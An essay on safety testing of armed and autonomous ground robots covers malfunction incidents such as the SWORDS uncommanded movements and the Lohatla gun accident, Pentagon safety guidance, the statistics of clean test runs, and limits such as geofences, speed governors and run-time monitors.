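Foster-Miller called this an urban legend. Its spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, and the company responded with double soldering and redundant circuits. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. A spring-applied brake would probably have prevented the slide, although Gizmodo thought nobody could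 do much about it.

If Foster-Miller's dates are right, all three faults occurred before the robots went to Iraq. After the uproar, Fahey wrote that SWORDS was still deployed. Popular Mechanics, whose interview with him gave rise to the rumour, also rejected it. But the magazine complained that Foster-Miller and its parent company, Qinetiq, had not explained the "technical issues" mentioned in an earlier statement, according to an extract in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* (2008).

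It is also unclear which part of the robot moved. Fahey spoke of the turret. Almost a decade later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis had moved at a demonstration for senior officers. These may have been different incidents. Of the three faults that Foster-Miller described, only the slide down the hill clearly involved the chassis.

In Iraq, the battlefield commander used the robots as fixed gun posts, with sandbags weighing down the chassis. Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller asked why the Army did not simply put the gun on a tripod. The sandbags would have resisted an uncommanded drive and helped to fix the robot's heading, but they could not stop the turret from moving by itself. If the robots had the same mounts as in 2006, a stray burst could still have landed anywhere along a front 460 metres wide at a distance of 400 metres. The Army had a requirement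 for 80 more armed robots but never fielded them.

### The South African gun accident

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the South African Army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatla. The gun was crewed rather than robotic, and its base stayed in place while the barrels swung round.

As defence minister, Lekota (2007) gave the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The crews were using manual mode, in which they aimed the gun and then clamped the barrel in position. In electric mode, the barrels are free to move and a computer keeps them within set boundaries. The right-hand gun jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others continued firing, which was normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the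 gun swung fully to the left, and one barrel fired a burst along the row.

Reports differ on the length of the burst. Lekota said it was 15 to 20 shots in under a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he said an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Guns of this family fire about nine rounds a second from each barrel, so 15 shots would take more than a second and a half, and an eighth of a second is long enough for only one or two.

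The military board of inquiry and the police both ruled out human negligence and a software fault, which early press reports had raised as a possibility. The board found that the connection between the traverse gearbox and a selector lever for the hand drive had broken, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. Investigators also found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the board said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended redesigning and retesting the guns before the army accepted them back into service.

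These findings explain why the gun could swing, but the published accounts do not establish why the clamp failed to hold it, what started the movement, or whether the gun had end-stops. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested end-stops were missing, and that they would have prevented the swing and cut the mount's electrical and hydraulic power. He called this negligence, but he was an outsider and the board disagreed. The full report might have settled whether end-stops were fitted, but the minister's spokesman said its release was unlikely, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008).

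The gun had to turn about 90 degrees to fire along the row, so a working stop at 30 or even 60 degrees would have kept its shells away from the neighbouring crews. Spacing the guns farther apart would have helped much less, because the guns were firing at targets more than a kilometre away.

Previous firing had given little warning of the accident. Two days earlier, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of the eight guns, at least 4,000 rounds altogether, without an accident. Yet if 10 guns in 48 had sheared pins, a random eight would have had about a seven-in-eight chance of including at least one. The army would have learned more about this fault by inspecting the pins than by firing another thousand rounds. The repair was another opportunity to check for faults. After work on a jammed weapon, a UGV team can unload it and run the turret through its full arc before reloading.

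### What the Pentagon asks for

The Department of Defense's 2021 safety precepts for uncrewed systems cover weapons. Three of the five example mishaps in the department's guide involve weapons: firing inadvertently, firing at unintended targets and damaging the system's own vehicle. The precepts are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should document its reasons and have the responsible authority approve any added risk.

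The guide advises crews to load and energise weapons as late as possible. In a trial, this means driving the vehicle unloaded to the firing point, fixing its heading and clearing the area in front before loading. Somebody then has to walk up to the vehicle with live ammunition just before it fires, so the crew should first cut the power to the drive and turret, and restore it only when everyone is behind the gun. The guide also advises treating an uncrewed system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe, so the crew should take the same care when they return to unload.

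Under several design precepts, designers should prevent the weapon from firing without an order and from hitting its own vehicle or friendly ones. They should also minimise the chance of it firing at friendly forces or unintended targets. A switch commonly protects the vehicle by breaking the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at part of it, such as the antenna mast. Unlike a mechanical stop, the switch lets the turret keep turning, but it cannot stop a machine gun that keeps firing because its sear has failed.

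The precept on human consent states that a weapon should fire only with the consent of a human, or of the "control entity" under criteria that the operator has set or verified in advance. Since a control entity may be software, this allows a machine to approve an individual shot. Another precept limits autonomous software to targets that an authorised person has defined beforehand. For a first live-fire trial, it is more cautious to require a person to approve every shot, because testers do not yet know how well the software applies its criteria.

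The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed vehicles that a person drives remotely. It calls for rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, which means checking that the system meets its specification and that the specification suits its purpose. It also calls for developmental and operational tests, which must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. After changes to the software, testers must check that its critical safety features still work.

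A chained vehicle firing at a fixed target cannot meet the requirement for realism, so an armed prototype eventually has to move and shoot in the same test. The requirement to retest after changes also matters for restraint, because a new software version could alter how the turret responds to a lost signal, and an unloaded run on stands is an easy way to check.

The 2023 text may no longer be in force, so a team planning a trial should check which version applies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and it was due by 3 September.

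### An armed robot on four legs

In May 2026 Skyborne Technologies announced that its armed robot, CODiAQ, had received a Limited Safety Release from the US Department of War (Taylor, 2026, *Armed robotic quadruped to undergo special operations evaluations*). CODiAQ carries interchangeable weapons on the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, and a human operator stays in control. According to Skyborne, Army testers assessed it at Aberdeen Proving Ground, and the release clears it for operational testing and combat evaluations with special operations forces. A $6.5 million contract covers 14 robots and 28 weapon payloads.

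All of this comes from the company, and Taylor does not mention the release's limits, such as where the robot may fire, what ammunition it may use or how close people may stand. Without knowing these limits, outsiders cannot tell how much risk the Army accepted.

A gun is harder to restrain on a legged robot than on a wheeled one, because the robot's whole body can tilt. If the front and hind feet are 60 cm apart and the hind feet sink 5 cm into mud, a gun fixed to the robot's back tilts upward by almost 5 degrees. That is twice the error that sent a bullet over the 3-metre bank, and elevation stops on the mount would not prevent it. Cutting the power may also make the robot collapse and swing the barrel as it falls. An armed legged robot therefore needs a way to disable the weapon before its legs lose power. During live-fire trials, a frame that holds the body level would be safer than a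 slack overhead line.

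## What a restrained test shows about autonomous software

Several times a second, a self-driving vehicle reads its sensors, updates a map of its surroundings, plans a path and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Even if the two-tonne prototype does this on its chain for a week without incident, the team cannot conclude that the software is safe to drive, because a chained vehicle uses only a small part of its software and the chain alters what its sensors measure.

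### What the software never has to do

A vehicle crossing a wood at 5 metres per second, with an obstacle every 10 metres, must steer around 1,800 obstacles an hour. On a 5-metre chain in a tidy yard, the same vehicle may face only one or two, and it can acceptably respond to each by stopping. Its software therefore never has to make choices such as whether to pass a tree on the left, over soft ground, or on the right, where a soldier is kneeling.

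A chained vehicle moves slowly, so it can also pass a test when its software recognises people too late for higher speeds. Suppose the software first recognises a person at 15 metres, and the vehicle has the same system delay and braking as in the earlier stopping-distance example. At 5 metres per second the vehicle stops in 7.1 metres and would pass every time. At 10 metres per second it needs 20.5 metres and hits the person.

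The surroundings matter as much as the speed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists dozens of factors that can affect an autonomous system, including sun angle, surface hardness, wildlife and bystanders, and estimates that they could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. One of its examples is a vision system that seems to recognise stop signs but actually reacts to a certain shade of red. That system would appear to work correctly in a yard where the only red object is a stop sign.

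A pen allows some driving, but its floor is usually flat. *System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots* (Norris and Patterson, 2019) separates obstacles into static, moving and "negative" ones, such as holes, which on-board sensors may struggle to detect. Even a month of driving in a flat concrete pen may not test whether a vehicle can detect holes.

### Sensors that disagree

Restraint also gives the software combinations of readings that it would rarely meet on a road. The table compares the main ones.

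| Input | On stands, wheels turning | On a tight chain, wheels stalled | Driving freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensors | Travel | No travel | Travel |
| Satellite position | No travel | No travel | Travel |
| Motor load | Very low | Very high | Varies with the ground |
| Camera view | Fixed | Fixed | Changing |

Wheels 0.8 metres across cover about 2.5 metres per turn. If they turn once a second with the vehicle on stands, the wheel sensors register about 150 metres of travel in a minute, but the satellite receiver registers none. Driving software usually combines such readings into a single estimate of position and rejects any that differ too much from its predicted values.

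Simple navigation software might reject satellite readings more than 6 metres from its current position estimate. If the satellite signal drops out for the first three seconds of a restrained test, the wheel readings move the estimate forward 7.5 metres while the vehicle stays still. The software then rejects every later satellite reading, although they are all correct. If the mission is to drive 100 metres and stop, the wheels stop after 40 seconds, and the testers may record a success even though the position estimate was wrong by 100 metres.

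Better software would treat the disagreement as wheelspin and halt. The testers would then learn that the wheelspin check works, but they still wouldn't learn how the vehicle drives.

When a vehicle is chained, trouble is more likely to come from the speed controller. Many controllers add up the shortfall between the requested and measured speed, and open the throttle further as the total grows. This helps a vehicle climb a hill. Suppose the throttle opens by 10 per cent for each metre of accumulated shortfall, and the software requests 2 metres per second while the chain holds the wheels still. After five seconds the shortfall reaches 10 metres and the vehicle is pulling at full throttle. If somebody releases the chain at that moment, the vehicle surges forward. Designers can cap the total, and a chained test is a good way to check that they have.

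A pen can make unsafe software look cautious. If the laser scanner detects a wall in every direction, the software may find no route to its goal and keep the vehicle still. The same software might drive into a crowd if it detected a gap.

Testers can remove some of these conflicts by supplying artificial readings that match the motion of the restrained vehicle's wheels. A rolling road puts a realistic load on the wheels, and a signal generator can make the satellite receiver register the same travel as the wheel sensors. The cameras then need matching images too, and the test becomes more like a simulation as the team imitates more of the vehicle's surroundings.

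### The humanoid that pulled down its crane

Restraint can also provoke a fault. On 19 July 2025 Cix Liv of REK, a robot-fighting company, posted a video of a humanoid robot hanging from a crane. The robot flailed its arms and legs until the crane toppled, Futurism reported. Liv blamed human error, saying his team had run a "full body policy" while the robot's feet were off the ground.

A policy in this sense is a neural network that converts sensor readings into joint movements. Engineers train it by simulating the robot many times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026). A legged robot's physics depend on whether a foot is swinging freely or planted and pushing on the rest of the body, as The Robot Report explains in an article on the robot maker Agility. Pushing with a planted foot can bring a tilting body upright, but the same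 command only swings the leg if the foot is in the air. The tilt remains, so the controller applies a stronger correction, and each correction can make the hanging body swing further.

Unitree's H1 humanoid weighs 47 kg, and its strongest joints can exert 360 newton-metres of torque. At a foot 0.8 metres from the joint, that produces a force of 450 newtons, about the robot's own weight. A crane that can support the robot while it hangs still may therefore topple when the robot thrashes.

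Liv's explanation is consistent with the physics, but there is little evidence for it. Ngo (2025) noted in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that nobody had independently verified the clip, and Futurism could not rule out a publicity stunt. Ngo identified the robot as an H1, but Futurism identified it as Unitree's smaller G1. Neither report includes data from the robot that would show what its controller was doing.

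A similar clip had appeared in May 2025, showing an H1 thrashing beside two people. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* relayed a theory that the robot, tethered by its head, had sensed it was falling and kept trying to recover. It also suggested that the handlers might have run a program that went wrong. Unitree had confirmed neither account.

The mechanism is plausible enough to guard against, whatever happened in these clips. Designers can prevent the balance controller from starting until sensors in the feet detect the robot's weight. A slack overhead line is also better than a taut one because the feet still carry the load. On an armed four-legged robot like the one Skyborne announced, the crew should remove the ammunition before lifting the feet off the ground.

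The thrashing would also be poor evidence about how the robot behaves on its feet. Liv reported afterwards that it could still walk. A team that sees a fault under restraint has to check whether the restraint caused it before rewriting software that may work on the ground.

### How much a clean record proves

Testers can calculate how much a series of successful runs supports a claim of safety. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

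After 300 clean runs, the team can say that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. For the same reason, the hundred quiet switch-ons in the opening example could not rule out a vehicle that lurches on 3 per cent of switch-ons. The table is based on 20 runs a day.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1 day |
| 100 | 3% | 5 days |
| 300 | 1% | 15 days |
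| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | More than 4 years |

The same rule applies to operating time. If failures occur at a constant average rate, 30,000 hours without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per 10,000 hours. A single vehicle running eight hours a day would need more than ten years to reach that total, while ten identical vehicles would need about one year.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1 per cent or higher, at most about one team in twenty would get 300 clean runs. It is not the probability that this vehicle is safe. The 1 per cent figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true failure rate could be far lower. With one failure in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 470 runs to support the same claim. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new version, and the count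 starts again.

Scott Sanders of Forterra, the company that converted the MAUL pickup, said that proving reliability when things go wrong takes "millions of testing miles", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift*. Forterra sells such systems, and a high standard may keep out competitors, but the arithmetic supports his claim. A million miles without a failure would show only that the vehicle fails less than about three times per million miles. At 10 mph (16 km/h), one vehicle would need more than 11 years of continuous driving to cover that distance.

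The rule depends on two conditions that restrained tests rarely meet. One is that the runs are independent, and 300 switch-ons in one warm afternoon hardly are. If the vehicle lurches only when its battery is cold, none of those runs will show the fault. In the extreme case, a program that always gives the same output for the same input will pass 300 identical tests if it passes one, so the other 299 add no information.

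The runs also have to resemble later use. Suppose a fraction c of the vehicle's future work resembles the restrained test. Its overall failure rate will be:

c × (rate in situations like the test) + (1 − c) × (rate in all other situations)

Three hundred runs without a failure put the first rate below 1 per cent but do not limit the second. If c is 20 per cent, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 80 per cent (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 100%). Nobody expects the prototype to fail that often, but the reasons for expecting a lower rate must come from something other than those 300 runs.

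The probability of a software failure describes how often the vehicle will meet inputs that make its program fail. Some engineers dislike applying probabilities to software at all, because a program does not wear out like a bearing and a fault causes the same error whenever the same inputs occur. But nobody knows in advance which inputs the vehicle will meet. Those inputs can differ between places, so a record from one place can be misleading in another.

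### New software and new ground

Strictly, each change to the software resets the count of runs. A team that makes 100 runs a week and installs a new version every Monday never has more than 100 runs on any version, so the bound stays at 3 per cent however long the trial lasts. Fast updates are now a selling point. David Barnett of RTI, which makes software that connects sensors and applications, told Inside Unmanned Systems that modern designs allow updates within months, weeks or even days.

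Discarding all earlier test evidence after a software update is often too strict. If a new version only changes the colour of a warning on the operator's screen, and engineers can show that the driving code is the same, most of the old evidence still applies. This is much harder to show for a retrained neural network. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. A network retrained to recognise people in tall grass may become worse at recognising them beside a wall.

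Some software may also change without an update. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until the vehicle reaches a dirt road. A test result for such a system describes the software only as it was on the day of the test.

Companies may have little time to test one version of their software before the next. At an Army competition in Hawaii in November 2026, soldiers tested ground vehicles from six companies for carrying supplies and evacuating casualties. The companies then had about 45 days to improve the vehicles before the next assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. Even if a company had frozen its software on the first day and run one vehicle around the clock, it would have collected only 1,080 hours. If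 the vehicle never failed, those hours would support a claim of less than one failure in 360 hours.

A change of terrain can invalidate the test record even if the software stays the same. Suppose a vehicle fails once in 1,000 runs on open grass and once in 20 in woodland. If a tenth of its runs are in woodland and the rest on grass, it fails on about 0.6 per cent of all runs. If it moves to a unit that works half the time in woodland, the failure rate rises to about 2.6 per cent, and a claim of "below 1 per cent" is no longer true.

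Colonel Shermoan Daiyan, an Army official at the Hawaii event, pointed out that a system that struggles in jungle could still be useful in Europe. Evaluators in Hawaii had seen vehicles that lacked mobility or were too top-heavy to be stable, problems that a chained test on level ground would have missed.

### Scenarios on a closed course

Once the vehicle is off its chain, testers need to choose situations deliberately, because waiting for unusual ones takes too long. TOP 02-2-547, the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's 2020 procedure for vehicles that might use public roads, gives a method for choosing them. It lists manoeuvres such as straight driving, curves and reversing, along with speeds, weather, road conditions, light levels and obstacles. The first run is in a straight line on a clear, dry day with no obstacles.

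Combining everything in those lists gives about 630,000 scenarios, although some make little sense, such as a dry road in heavy rain. At ten minutes each, they would take 12 years of continuous driving. Testers therefore use design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a smaller set of runs that still separates the effects of different factors.

One of the Command's examples tests whether a vehicle detects moving obstacles. It combines two levels of visibility, three obstacles (an adult, a car and a cyclist) and three speeds, which gives 18 combinations. Each combination is run six times, for 108 runs in total. If the vehicle succeeds about 85 per cent of the time, as the design assumes, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points.

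This test is a good way to find out whether fog makes detection worse, but it cannot show that a vehicle is safe around people. If the vehicle detects the cyclist in fog at 40 mph in all six runs, the upper bound on its failure rate under those conditions is still 39 per cent. If it has no failures in all 108 runs, the upper bound across all the combinations is 2.7 per cent. That figure also gives each combination equal weight, which real traffic would not.

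The Command asks testers to record separately whether the vehicle observed the obstacle, whether it recognised the obstacle correctly, and whether it responded correctly. Separate records help testers identify vehicles that respond correctly by luck. A vehicle that mistakes a mannequin for a rock and stops will pass if testers record only its response. It may later drive as close to a real person as it would to a rock, just as that person steps sideways.

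The procedure also includes forced failures, such as a camera losing power, a flat tyre or a broken cooling fan. The Command recommends simulating many of these because there are too many combinations to try on a course.

The Command lists only paved and gravel surfaces. The standard adult obstacle is a six-foot (1.8-metre) mannequin in a black shirt and blue trousers, although testers may change the clothes to suit the surroundings. A team preparing to cross a wood would need to add mud, ditches, tall grass and people lying down in camouflage.

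Norris and Patterson suggest a practical order for testing field robots. Testers choose one environment and one type of task, then add obstacles until the robot handles the hardest planned case or fails. Next they make the task harder, and finally the terrain. If a failure reveals a design flaw, the robot goes back to its designers. Changing one thing at a time makes faults easier to trace, but it can miss faults that appear only when two conditions combine, such as low sun and a wet road, so a designed experiment is a useful complement.

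### Recordings and simulations

Testers can try new software on sensor data recorded during an earlier trip. An operator drives the vehicle over real ground while it stores raw sensor readings. Engineers mark where the people and obstacles were, then run each new version of the software on the recording and count what it misses. The U.S. Army Developmental Test Command's 2008 procedure calls for accurate digital models of test courses, so that testers can compare the vehicle's map with the actual course. It also calls for the vehicle's logs because they make a test repeatable.

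Recordings are much better for testing perception than for testing decisions. If the new software would have steered left where the old vehicle went right, the next frame still shows the view from the right. The number of frames can also overstate the evidence. Ten hours of video at ten frames a second contains 360,000 frames, but if the vehicle passed only 40 people, there were 40 encounters. Detecting all 40 people puts the upper bound on the miss rate at about 7 per cent, and the claim would be weaker if the encounters were similar to one another.

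Developers can also tune their software to a recording they have seen, perhaps without meaning to. The 2024 manual therefore calls for a separate set of test data that testers keep from the developers. It should include both new and familiar kinds of examples. When testers reveal the details of a failure so that developers can fix it, that example is no longer independent, and the team has to find another.

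A simulation can respond to the vehicle's decisions, and a simulated crash hurts nobody, so testers can repeat a dangerous scenario, such as a child running out from behind a truck, a thousand times. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook describes simulations that can run faster than real time and cover trillions of scenarios. Some driving software works properly only at normal speed, however, and speeding it up may make the results less realistic. A team could still run 100 copies of the simulation at normal speed and collect 30,000 hours of simulated driving in less than two weeks.

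The 3/n rule then applies to the simulated world. Three million runs without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million there, but a mistake in the simulation affects every run, so more runs would not reveal it. Suppose the simulated tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.8, and the vehicle brakes from 36 km/h and stops 5 metres short of a person. If the real vehicle braked from the same point on wet grass with a coefficient of 0.3, it would hit the person at about 21 km/h.

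Engineers call such differences the reality gap. *HuB* (2025), a study of balance in humanoid robots, attributes much of the gap to errors in simulating friction and contact with the ground. The researchers tried to make their controller more robust by training it with noisy sensors and frequent pushes. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* describes another humanoid, whose performance fell when researchers moved its controller from simulation to the real machine. They then collected data from the real robot to deal with the mismatch. Both projects studied legged robots, so they don't measure the gap for off-road vehicles. But a vehicle on mud also depends on contact with the ground, and its grip may change every few metres.

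The usual check is to repeat real runs in the simulator and compare the results. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends comparing the spread as well as the average. If the real vehicle stops between 8 and 20 metres and the simulated one always stops at 14, the averages may match while the simulation misses every dangerous case. The department's 2021 safety precepts also require the intended user or an appropriate agency to verify, validate and accredit any simulation that supports a decision to buy a system.

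### What the Pentagon's guidance asks for

The Pentagon's main document on testing an autonomous vehicle is its September 2025 guidebook, one of several it has recently published on testing autonomy and AI. The guidebook advises testers to combine methods because none is sufficient alone. Methods that cover many situations have to simplify them, while realistic field tests are too slow and expensive to cover more than a few.

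The Department of Defense recommends starting with a single component, such as a camera and the software that detects targets in its pictures. Testers run it through large batches of simulated cases to find where it begins to fail. They then use the more expensive live tests on cases near that point, because a test the system is certain to pass or fail provides little new evidence. When live and simulated results conflict, they look for the error in the model, correct it and run the batch again. They then add components and repeat the process until they are testing the whole vehicle.

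By this reasoning, testing the vehicle on a chain for a tenth day, after nine without incident, is a poor use of time. Everyone expects it to pass again, and the conditions in which it would start to fail are out on the course.

In February 2025, the department also published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. It covers how AI affects the planning, running and analysis of tests, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The office responsible for it acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

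The 2024 manual concerns later tests, in which soldiers use a system under realistic conditions. It requires plans for simulating rare and dangerous situations and for deciding which changes after delivery should trigger more testing. But it concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning until test methods mature. Engineers now use reinforcement learning to train the controllers of many walking robots, including the kind of whole-body controller that Liv blamed for the toppled crane.

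The guidebook advises continuing to test systems after soldiers have received them, partly because many serious failures are very rare. This advice is realistic, but it means soldiers will be present when some of the remaining faults appear.

### What restrained tests are good at finding

Restrained tests are best at revealing faults that appear often. The table shows the chance that 30 runs on stands will reveal a fault at least once, assuming that the fault can occur on a stand.

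| How often the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Every run | 100% |
| 1 run in 10 | 96% |
| 1 run in 100 | 26% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 3% |

Wiring and interface faults tend to be among the main faults that a restrained test reveals. A single run will expose swapped wires that make a "left" command steer right, or a planning program that sends speeds in miles per hour to a controller that expects metres per second. The controller would treat a request for 5 mph as 5 metres per second, which is more than twice as fast. On an open course, the team might discover this mistake only as the vehicle accelerated towards them.

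Faults found early are also quicker to fix. On stands, a technician can stop the wheels, swap the wires and try again in a few minutes, whereas on a course the team may first have to recover a damaged vehicle and investigate an accident. A fault may also be easier to identify when the vehicle is doing only one thing.

Stands also allow a limited test of the whole chain from camera to brake. With everyone outside the danger area, testers can slide a mannequin along a rail into the camera's view and time how long the wheels take to stop. They can also unplug the camera while the wheels are turning and check whether the software detects the loss. These tests cannot show how well the vehicle will recognise people in a wood, but a vehicle that keeps turning its wheels with the camera unplugged is not ready to drive there.

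A restrained test is most valuable when the vehicle fails it, because one genuine failure proves that a fault exists, whereas hundreds of successes can only put an upper limit on how common faults are under those conditions. The tests are quick, so a team can repeat the important ones after every update, including a check that the emergency stop still overrides the driving software. Finding an error such as reversed steering in a new version easily justifies half an hour of testing on stands.

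## Limits that stay on when the chain comes off

A chain needs no sensors to limit how far a vehicle can go. When testers take it off, they need limits built into the vehicle, such as a cap on speed, a boundary drawn on a map, or a monitor that overrides the driving software. All of these depend on sensors, so testers have to know what happens when a reading is wrong.

### Speed governors

A speed governor keeps the vehicle below a set speed. An electronic governor usually calculates the vehicle's speed from wheel speed and closes the throttle as the vehicle nears the limit. The lower speed shortens the stopping distance and makes any collision less violent, but the governor does not limit where the vehicle goes. At 1 metre per second, a runaway could still be 3.6 km away after an hour.

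Some sensing errors do little harm. If the wheels spin in mud, the governor slows a vehicle that is already moving slowly. If somebody fits tyres 10 per cent larger, a vehicle limited to 10 km/h will do 11. A broken sensor wire is much more dangerous, because the speed may then read as zero and the governor would not close the throttle. A sensor on a second wheel can reveal the fault, and the governor should cut the drive if the two readings differ by more than turning would cause.

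On hills, a governor has to control the brakes as well as the throttle, because a vehicle can speed up with the throttle closed. A vehicle rolling freely down a 10-degree slope gains about 1.7 metres per second every second, so it could go from 10 to 40 km/h in five seconds.

The right speed limit depends on how rough the ground is. *Real-time Terrain Analysis for Off-road Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a governor that limits a robot to 2 metres per second, or to 1 when the measured roughness passes a threshold. A faster vehicle slowing from 10 to 5 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared would travel 9.4 metres as it braked, so its sensors would have to detect rough ground at least that far ahead.

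### Virtual fences

A geofence is a boundary that exists only as coordinates in software. In *PCARNN-DCBF*, Yu and Scheidegger (2025) distinguish passive geofences, which only issue a warning, from active ones, which brake or steer the vehicle, and list proving grounds among the uses of geofences. If people are outside the boundary, the fence has to be active and "hard", meaning that the vehicle must never cross it.

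The software calculates the distance from the vehicle to the nearest edge of the fence, counting it as positive inside and negative outside. Because a moving vehicle needs room to stop, Yu and Scheidegger's controller acts before the distance reaches zero. It predicts the vehicle's motion and makes the smallest change to braking or steering that should keep it inside. Steering away lets a test continue, but they recommend a controlled stop after a critical failure. They evaluated the controller in CARLA, a driving simulator, so the results do not show how well it works in real mud or with a real satellite receiver.

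An error in the vehicle's measured position shifts where its geofence takes effect. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), a paper on monitoring autonomous aircraft, explains that reflected signals or too few satellites can make a GPS position inaccurate. It suggests comparing the GPS receiver's speed reading with a speed calculated from an accelerometer. This should catch a sudden jump but may miss a slow drift. If the accelerometer reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, the calculated speed will be 3 metres per second too high after a minute, so the check has to tolerate differences of about that size or restart often.

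A geofence may also be drawn in the wrong place, even if the receiver works correctly. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) lists badly defined fences, bad weather, faulty actuators and receiver failures among the reasons drones stray into forbidden airspace. Yu and Scheidegger add outdated maps and deliberate manipulation of satellite signals. Testers can find a misplaced corner by carrying the receiver around the boundary before the vehicle drives. They cannot rule out a position error that appears later, so people should not stand just outside a geofence, even though they might do so with a chain.

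### Where braking has to begin

A vehicle approaching the fence must begin braking at least v²/2a + vt away from it, where v is its speed, a is its braking deceleration and t is the delay before the brakes act. This is the stopping-distance formula for an emergency stop, except that t includes only the system delay, because the computer triggers the brakes. At 8 metres per second with a half-second delay, the vehicle travels 4 metres before it starts to slow. The table adds an allowance for position error and another for the distance between the antenna, which the software tracks, and the front bumper, which reaches the fence first.

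| Part of the margin | Dry ground (a = 4 m/s²) | Wet grass (a = 2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 8 m | 16 m |
| Delay | 4 m | 4 m |
| Position error | 3 m | 3 m |
| Antenna to front bumper | 2 m | 2 m |
| Total | 17 m | 25 m |

If the designers assume dry ground and the grass is wet, the vehicle could stop 8 metres outside the fence. If the ground is dry but the measured position is off by 15 metres instead of the assumed 3, the vehicle could stop 12 metres outside, even if the brakes work perfectly.

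A fixed margin of 17 metres on every side of a 100 by 60 metre field wastes space, leaving only 29 per cent of the area for driving at full speed. Software can reduce the margin as the vehicle slows, to only 6.5 metres at 2 metres per second on dry ground, but the fence then relies on the speed reading as well as the position.

### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor is a simple, checked program or circuit that overrides complex software when a limit is about to be broken. The standards body ASTM sets out a general design in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. Its authors had uncrewed aircraft in mind, but the same steps work for a ground vehicle at a fence:

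1. The driving software, which ASTM calls the complex function, proposes a speed and a steering angle.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares readings that ought to agree.
3. A safety monitor uses the checked data to work out whether the vehicle is about to leave its permitted limits.
4. If it is not, a switch passes the proposed command to the motors and brakes. If it is, the switch takes its commands from a recovery function, which might simply apply full braking.
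5. The monitor can hand control back once the vehicle is safely within its limits and the driving software is behaving acceptably again.

The standard distinguishes the limit from the threshold that triggers recovery. In the example above, the fence is the limit and the threshold is 17 metres inside it. Recovery takes place in the strip between them. If the vehicle crosses the fence, the whole system has failed, even if the monitor acted promptly.

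The system protects people only in conditions where the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor needs a clear view of the sky and the brakes can hold the vehicle only on slopes of up to 15 degrees, the system protects nobody in a dense wood or on a 20-degree bank. ASTM requires designers to work out the conditions in which both functions work and keep the system within them. Designers also have to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

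This design means engineers only have to verify the simple parts thoroughly. The driving software can contain a neural network that nobody fully understands, and ASTM expects developers to update the software without repeating the whole certification. Evidence about an unchanged monitor remains valid as long as the new version keeps the vehicle within the conditions that evidence covers, so an update doesn't reset the whole test record. ASTM still warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for poor driving software. The US Air Force already uses a version of this design on its F-16s, where the "complex function" is the pilot and an autopilot takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

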